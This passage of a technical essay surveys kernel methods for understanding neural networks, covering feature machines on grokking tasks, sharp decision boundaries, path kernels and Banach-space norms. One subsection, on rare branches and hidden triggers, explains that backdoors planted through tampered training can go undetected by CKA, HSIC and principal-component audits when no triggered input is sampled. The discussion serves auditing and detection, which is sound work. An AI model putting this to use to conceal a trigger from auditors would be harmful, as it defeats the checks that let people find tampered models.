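Two further tests suggest that the RFM's weakness lies in how it learns M, not in kernel regression. Pasternak used the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% wrong labels as inputs to regression with a fixed Laplace kernel, which resembles the Gaussian kernel but uses the distance instead of its square. This gave almost perfect accuracy at every noise level and outperformed the network. At noise levels above 16%, the comparison favours the kernel because its features came from cleaner labels, but features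 from a network trained with 32% wrong labels also did far better than the RFM. Random circulant features, which use no labels, again helped greatly.

A network can have good features and still give wrong answers. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), heavy label noise prevented ReLU networks from generalising, but their weights largely kept the wave structure needed for modular addition. Idealised models built from the phases of those waves reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the networks themselves.

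Pasternak also modified the RFM to multiply the labels by the inverse of the Gram matrix before each fit, average M over recent iterations and use a ridge term of 0.01 instead of 0.00001. On noisy addition and multiplication, the modified version closed 64% of the gap to networks on average. Pasternak made the three changes together, so it is unclear which of them caused the improvement. The larger ridge term might have closed part of the gap on its own, because with almost no ridge penalty the original RFM fits the wrong labels nearly exactly, and its gradients then reflect them.

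### The geometry of learning from isolated examples

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, call a classifier "normal-aligned" if, near each training input xᵢ, its outputs vary only along the direction of xᵢ, so that the matrix of slopes is cᵢxᵢᵀ for some vector cᵢ. They prove that such a classifier minimises the training loss under a limit on its slopes and offsets, provided that the loss on each example can change independently of the others. They treat grokking tasks as typical cases of this kind.

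Penalising the size of the slopes made networks generalise sooner. Over ten random starts, the average time to generalise fell from 2,000 to 101 epochs on a parity of a few bits, and from 265 to 166 on modular addition. Another theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, once the loss gradients on the training examples have stopped changing. If a measure of alignment then starts to change faster or more slowly, the NTK cannot be fixed.

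The argument is weaker for RFMs. If alignment were exact, M would be a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the paper states that the RFM's updates preserve this form. Two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough for a counterexample. The identity matrix has the required form, which here allows only diagonal matrices. But with a Laplace kernel, the gradient at each input points along the line to the other one, so the next M is proportional to

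(1, −1; −1, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The form also does not fit modular addition. It would make the entry linking a to b zero unless (a, b) was a training pair, whereas a circulant block has entries for unseen pairs as well.

Walker and colleagues tested RFMs only on ordinary tabular data. Initializing M with the input covariance instead of the identity lowered test accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2% and the success rate of deliberate attacks on correct predictions from 71.6% to 68.3%.

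### What an adaptive kernel still cannot do

In each iteration, an RFM is an ordinary kernel method whose predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The dimension bound does not apply to it because that space depends on the labels. The random circulant kernel is fixed and also succeeds, but the people who chose it knew that the task was addition. The difficulty of these problems therefore comes from choosing a kernel without knowledge of the task, rather than from predicting with a kernel.

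An RFM adapts its kernel only by stretching and mixing the input coordinates linearly, so its success depends on how the inputs are encoded. When Pasternak encoded each number by its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7, RFMs learned little, although networks also did poorly.

As with exclusive-or, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a perfect parity predictor has a 1 on the diagonal for each relevant bit and zeros everywhere else. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the derivatives with respect to different bits are uncorrelated.

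For a parity of three bits out of 20, a kernel with this M would help greatly, because it ignores the other 17 bits and leaves only eight patterns to learn. But this M is hard to find, because a rotation-invariant kernel gives all 1,140 three-bit parities the same learnability. With 100 examples, each has a learnability of at most 100/1,140, or about 0.09, so the first fit contains little information about which three bits matter.

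For the parity of all the bits, the average gradient outer product is the identity, the same matrix the recursive feature machine started with. Even perfect gradients would therefore leave the kernel rotation-invariant, and the exponential bound for such kernels would still apply. A deep network can instead compute products such as x₁x₂ in one layer and multiply them in the next. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a solution, and the theorem of Daniely and Malach covers only parities of a small share of the bits.

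## What do kernels miss when a network switches, rounds or selects?

Fixed kernels fail on parity because there are too many parity functions for them to learn from a few examples. Networks also act discretely in simpler ways, such as when a unit switches off or a language model picks one word out of thousands. A smooth kernel gives a large norm to any function with a sharp boundary, and a branch that few inputs take has little effect on a score averaged over inputs. Each problem affects only some kernel methods. One kernel handles switching directly by counting the gates that two inputs both open. Replacing the Hilbert norm with one that favours sparse solutions gives single neurons a small norm, but this idea has not yet produced an interpretability method.

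### Where networks act discretely

| Operation | What is discrete | Does the result jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary | No input exists between two tokens |
| ReLU gate | The unit is on or off | No, only the slope changes |
| Expert routing | A router runs only a few of many feedforward blocks for each token | Yes, unless the blocks agree |
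| Low-precision arithmetic | The hardware rounds each number to the nearest available level | Yes, by one level |
| Choice of the next token | One token comes out of a long list of scores | Yes |

Selection can magnify tiny differences. If the two highest-scoring tokens have scores of 5.001 and 5.000, raising the second by 0.002 makes the model choose it instead and continue from different text. The two cases are nearly identical under the final layer's kernel, because it compares activations before the choice. Rounding alone can cause such a change, since 8-bit numbers covering −1 to 1 are about 0.008 apart.

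### The price of a sharp boundary

Suppose that a function f equals +1 at one activation vector and −1 at another, a distance δ away. The reproducing property limits how much f can change between two inputs to ‖f‖ times the distance between their feature vectors. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the square of that distance is

2 − 2exp(−δ²/2σ²) ≤ δ²/σ²,

so ‖f‖ ≥ 2σ/δ. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the norm is at least 200. As δ shrinks to zero the bound grows without limit, so a function with a true jump lies outside the space altogether.

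Experiments use finite samples, and on a finite set of distinct points a Gaussian kernel can fit any labels, including a switch between close neighbours. Continuity does not rule out the switch either, because every function on such a set is continuous. Any switch therefore belongs to the RKHS on 10,000 distinct stored activations, and only its norm is informative.

The norm also depends on the kernel's width. For the same two points, the minimum norm is about 20 with σ = 0.1 and 2.3 with σ = 0.01. A narrow kernel allows a sharp boundary with a small norm, but all labellings then need about the same norm, so the norm no longer separates a simple rule from random labels. The bound also depends on the sample. If the closest inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are a distance of 1 apart, the bound is only 2.3 even with σ = 1. To measure how sharp a boundary is, a researcher has to create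 close pairs, for example by moving an activation vector in small steps from one side to the other.

A later layer may already compute the switch. If one of its units outputs +1 on one side of the switch and −1 on the other, the function has a norm of at most 1 under that layer's kernel. A large fall in norm from one layer to the next, after normalising the scale of the activations, would suggest that the switch is computed between them.

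Networks also need larger weights to represent steeper functions, but the increase is much smaller in deep networks. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, show that the steepest slope of a ReLU network with L layers of weights is at most C^(L/2), where C is the sum of squared weights divided by L. A slope of 200 therefore needs squared weights totalling at least 400 with two layers, but only about 29 with ten. Ten layers with a single weight of 1.7 each are enough, since 1.7¹⁰ is about 200.

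### Rare branches and hidden triggers

HSIC and CKA can also miss rare behaviour because they are built from averages over pairs of inputs. Suppose a network takes a special branch on one input in 10,000. Only about one pair in 5,000 includes an input that takes the branch. Even if the branch reversed the sign of every activation in the layer, the linear CKA between the layer with the branch and the layer without it would be about 0.9996, provided the affected inputs were otherwise typical. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of including none that take the branch.

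Principal components have the same weakness. A unit that outputs 1 on the branch and 0 elsewhere has a variance of about 0.0001, so it comes near the bottom of the spectrum. It would have to output 100 on the branch to match a unit with variance 1.

A readout can still recover the branch with a weight of 1 on that unit, because a function's norm does not depend on how often each input occurs. But when ridge regression with λ = 0.001 is trained on representative data, it recovers only about 9% of the branch indicator, because errors on so few inputs barely affect the mean error. If half of the training inputs take the branch, it recovers more than 99%. A researcher who knows about the branch can therefore find it easily by collecting examples of it.

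A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show, usually because someone tampered with its training. Hidden triggers matter because the researcher does not know the switch exists. If the sample contains no triggered input, and the model's activations on the sample match those of a clean model, then the two models' Gram matrices are identical. No score computed from these matrices can distinguish the models, however large the sample or good the estimator.

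Gradients may not help either, because a ReLU that is off for every input in the sample contributes nothing to the empirical NTK. Tampering may leave traces on ordinary inputs, but they may be small. An audit therefore also needs evidence from beyond the sample, such as the weights or a search for inputs that activate ReLUs that stay off on ordinary data.

Once a suspected trigger is known, the inputs with that trigger should get their own kernel comparison. Pooling these few inputs with ordinary ones can hide the branch they activate, or let that branch dominate the score if it moves their representations very far.

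### Regions or functions?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within one region no ReLU switches on or off, so the network computes a single affine map. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, in research from the company Conjecture, propose these regions as units for describing what a network has learned, an approach they call the "polytope lens". They name each region by its spline code, a list with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Regions whose codes differ in few places usually have similar affine maps.

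"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" mainly challenges the idea that a feature is a direction in activation space. In a network without nonlinearities or offsets, scaling up a layer's activations scales all the class scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same. But in the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah. A direction may therefore keep its meaning only over a limited range of magnitudes, which the idea of features as directions does not specify.

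The experiments gave the polytope lens only partial support. Most clusters of similar spline codes in GPT-2 had a single recognisable meaning, but so did clusters of raw activations and most directions found by a standard matrix factorisation. Slightly more gates switched per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference was more robust in later layers.

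In another failed prediction, Black and colleagues expected many region boundaries where scaling up the activations changed the predicted class. They found that the boundaries were concentrated closer to the origin, and that the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. They say they are unsure whether the benefits justify the complexity.

In a published exchange about the proposal, a reader argued that the basic units are functions from the network's inputs to its activations. Kernel methods rest on the same view. Each region is one linear piece of such a function. Measuring how much the function's derivative changes between two points can replace counting the boundaries between them, and it also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. On this view, the scaling experiment is unsurprising, because enlarging some activations increases the norm of the corresponding functions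 and changes the layer's principal components.

Sharkey replied that the polytope lens extends to some smooth activation functions if the entries of the spline code can take values between 0 and 1. Sharkey agreed that there are many ways to see why the scaling result is unsurprising, and said it should surprise only someone who thinks of features as directions without a limited range. Sharkey also expected directions in the space of spline codes to interact, so adding them up would not always explain the network.

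The essay *On polytopes* largely supports the functional view, arguing that the shape of an individual region is mostly noise. If a sine curve is approximated by straight segments between random points, the lengths of the segments reveal little about the curve. The density of regions is informative because more of them occur where the function bends sharply, but then curvature is the quantity to study. Listing every region is also impractical, since a layer that applies a ReLU to each of 40 coordinates already has 2⁴⁰ regions, about a trillion.

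The two views describe the same function, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The functional view is currently better for summarising a large network, because region counts have not yet explained anything that curvature could not. But neither a direction nor an average curvature shows which gate was responsible for a particular decision.

### A kernel that counts shared paths

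Kernels can use the gates too. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, split a ReLU network into paths, each of which runs from one input coordinate through one unit per layer to the output. A path is active if all its gates are on. Ignoring offsets, the output is

f(x) = Σₚ xₚ · A(x, p) · v(p),

where xₚ is the input coordinate at which path p starts, A(x, p) is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise, and v(p) is the product of the weights along it. The numbers xₚA(x, p) are the features, and their inner product is the neural path kernel:

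k(x, x′) = (x·x′) · Λ(x, x′).

Here Λ is the number of paths that start at any one input coordinate and are active for both inputs. In a fully connected network, it is the number of units active for both inputs in each hidden layer, multiplied across the layers.

For the four-ReLU network that computes exclusive-or, each corner of the square opens a different gate, so Λ is 1 for a corner with itself and 0 for two different corners. Since x·x = 2 at each corner, the kernel is twice the identity, and exclusive-or has a squared norm of 4/2 = 2. The network has eight paths with weights of ±½, whose squares also add up to 2.

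This kernel jumps when an input crosses a gate's boundary, so its RKHS contains discontinuous functions. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs of length 1 that are 0.01 apart. The first input turns on 64 units, and the second turns on the same units except one. If we scale the kernel so that k(x, x) = 1 for the first input, a function that switches from +1 to −1 between them needs a norm of at least about 16, compared with 200 for the Gaussian kernel of width 1. Moving the inputs closer together hardly changes the minimum of 16. Sharp boundaries are therefore a problem for continuous kernels, not for kernels in general.

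Depth makes the path kernel more selective. If two inputs share three quarters of their active units in each of four layers, they share 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of their active paths. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant leaves its gate unchanged, so the path kernel avoids the rescaling problem that can bring CKA close to zero.

To test how much the gates matter, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used one network only to set the gates and trained the weights of a second network of the same shape from scratch. The table shows test accuracy when the gates came from a random network, when they came from a trained one, and for an ordinary ReLU network:

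| Network and data | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

The fixed NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network reaches 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The finite network with average pooling beat this kernel when its gates were learned but not when they were random, which suggests that its advantage comes from learning the gates. In a separate test on 200 images of the digits 4 and 7, the squared norm of the labels under the path kernel, scaled to a fixed total variance, fell during training.

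Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all of what a ReLU network learns. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that learned gates are nearly sufficient if the weights can be retrained on the same labels. With a different optimiser, learned gates also scored further below the ordinary convolutional network without pooling, at 63.1% against 67.0%.

Even simple gates can be enough to match the accuracy of a ReLU network. In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), a separate linear network sets the gates, so each gate opens on one side of a flat boundary in input space. This model reached 73.2% test accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a ReLU network and 40.8% for a network without gates. Fixing the gates also makes the rest of the network easier to analyse. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes gated deep linear networks, in which the gates select a pathway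 for each input and that pathway behaves as a linear network.

The path kernel counts every shared path equally and ignores the weights, which limits its use for interpretability. A path whose weights multiply to zero counts as much as one that determines the answer. If two inputs differ in one of 64 active gates in a single layer, they still share 98% of their paths, even if that gate controls a hidden trigger.

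### Including the weights

The affine map that applies at an input depends on both gates and weights. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges this map in a matrix with a row for each class. Each input coordinate has a column, which holds the coordinate multiplied by the slope of each class score along it. A last column holds the combined effect of all offsets, so each row adds up to the score for its class. At almost every input, two networks that compute the same function nearby have the same matrix, even if their architectures differ. If no input coordinate is zero, the matrix also determines the function throughout the surrounding region.

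Hidden activations do neither. Armenta rescaled units without changing the network's function, then compared the original and rescaled networks using standard similarity measures. None of the eight measures that returned a value scored the two as an exact match. The inner product of two such matrices is a kernel, and the rescaling would leave it unchanged at almost every input.

Yet the more faithful description of the function was not more useful for detecting adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, detectors that used the last hidden layer's activations did better than those that used the matrices with five of six detection methods and on all 16 attacks. Armenta does not claim that the matrices are better for any practical task.

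### Why one neuron is expensive

The NTK and other kernels of very wide networks can be costly even for a single ReLU unit. Consider a wide layer with random weights w and a readout v(w), which assigns a weight to each random unit:

f(x) = average over w of v(w) · ReLU(w·x).

The squared RKHS norm is the smallest average of v(w)². To approximate a single neuron, the readout can use only the random units that point in nearly the same direction. In 20 dimensions, about one direction in five million lies within 30 degrees of a given one. Spreading the neuron's weight evenly over these units requires v to be about five million there. The average of v² is then about five million, so the norm exceeds 2,000, and the result is still only an average over units near the neuron's direction.

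A better readout may be more efficient, but *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for any fixed distribution of features, there is a ReLU neuron they cannot approximate well unless the number of features or the size of the readout weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. The result also covers kernel methods. As with the dimension bound for parity, the obstacle is having to choose the features before knowing the target.

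### Norms that favour few neurons

The problem largely disappears if the norm averages |v| instead of v². For the cone of directions above, the average of |v| stays at 1 as the cone narrows to a single neuron. Francis Bach used a norm of this kind in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014). For a finite network whose incoming weight vectors have length 1, the norm is at most the sum of the absolute values of the readout weights.

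This norm does not come from an inner product, so the functions form a Banach space, which is a complete space with a norm, instead of a Hilbert space. It is a reproducing kernel Banach space (RKBS) if every input x has a constant C_x such that

|f(x)| ≤ C_x‖f‖

for all functions f in the space. A small norm therefore still limits the function's values.

Ordinary training with weight decay already favours a small norm of this kind. For one ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, the penalty is v² + ‖w‖². Rescaling the unit without changing its function can reduce this to a minimum of 2|v|·‖w‖. Weight decay then penalises the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the units, which is the sparse norm up to a factor of two if we ignore offsets.

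Rosasco's MIT course lecture *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS* gives the corresponding representer theorem. When we minimise a suitable training error on n examples plus a multiple of this norm, some solution has at most n neurons. Kernel regression only has to find the coefficients of n functions known in advance, but here the directions of the neurons are also unknown, so the theorem does not reduce learning to a linear system.

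Rosasco also points out that an RKBS has no kernel in the usual sense. Researchers can define a function that plays part of the same role. For neural networks, this function is K(x, w) = ReLU(w·x), which compares an input x with a neuron w rather than with another input, so it gives no symmetric Gram matrix. CKA, HSIC and kernel PCA start from such a matrix and therefore have no direct counterpart in these spaces.

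### Extensions to deep networks

*Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to deep networks by composing functions from several such spaces, and proves that the best solution can have finitely many neurons in every layer. However, the composed functions do not form a linear space, because the sum of two of them need not be a composition of the same kind.

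*Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (Heeringa, Spek and Brune, 2025) composes the kernels instead, which keeps the space linear and gives it a norm. The space contains every deep network. On N data points, every function in the space matches a deep network with at most N units per layer, and these networks can all share the same weights except in the last layer. So on a finite sample, we can again infer little about what a particular network computes from its membership in the space.

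Other recent papers generalise the theory without making it easier to apply. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* (2025) covers networks with several outputs but deals mainly with shallow ones. *Generalized Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) proves that an abstract version of the training problem has a sparse solution. *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (de la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco, 2026) treats networks with a fixed architecture and shows that bounded function values alone do not guarantee a representer theorem in a Banach space.

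The analysis by Ongie and Parhi is closest to ordinary training because it starts from weight decay. They assign each function the smallest C among all networks of depth L that compute it or come arbitrarily close. For networks without nonlinearities, this value is the sum of the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions.

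If one function passes on only the first of two coordinates and another passes on only the second, each has a single nonzero singular value of 1, so its penalty is 1 at any depth. Their average has two singular values of ½, so its penalty is ½ + ½ = 1 with two layers, but √½ + √½, or about 1.41, with four. The four-layer penalty is therefore higher for the average than for either function. It can't be a norm, because the average of two functions with norm 1 has a norm of at most 1.

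Ongie and Parhi prove that deep ReLU networks have the same property if they have more than two layers of weights and at least two inputs and two outputs. The cost, raised to the power L/2, is therefore only a quasi-norm, which satisfies a weaker form of the triangle inequality. The space of Heeringa and colleagues has a true norm, which must therefore differ from this quasi-norm in such cases. Ongie and Parhi also show that N training examples never require hidden layers wider than N² units.

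None of these extensions has yet produced an interpretability method. The theorems show that good sparse solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them or that their neurons have a recognisable meaning. De la Higuera and colleagues explicitly leave out training dynamics, generalisation and the efficiency of algorithms. Rosasco adds that the theory for shallow networks does not address how networks build functions from simpler ones, which is probably central to the success of convolutional networks and transformers.

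It is hard even to measure how large the weights must be to compute a trained network's function. The sum of the network's squared weights gives an upper limit, but the true value is the minimum over all networks that compute the same function, and no practical way to search them is known for deep networks.
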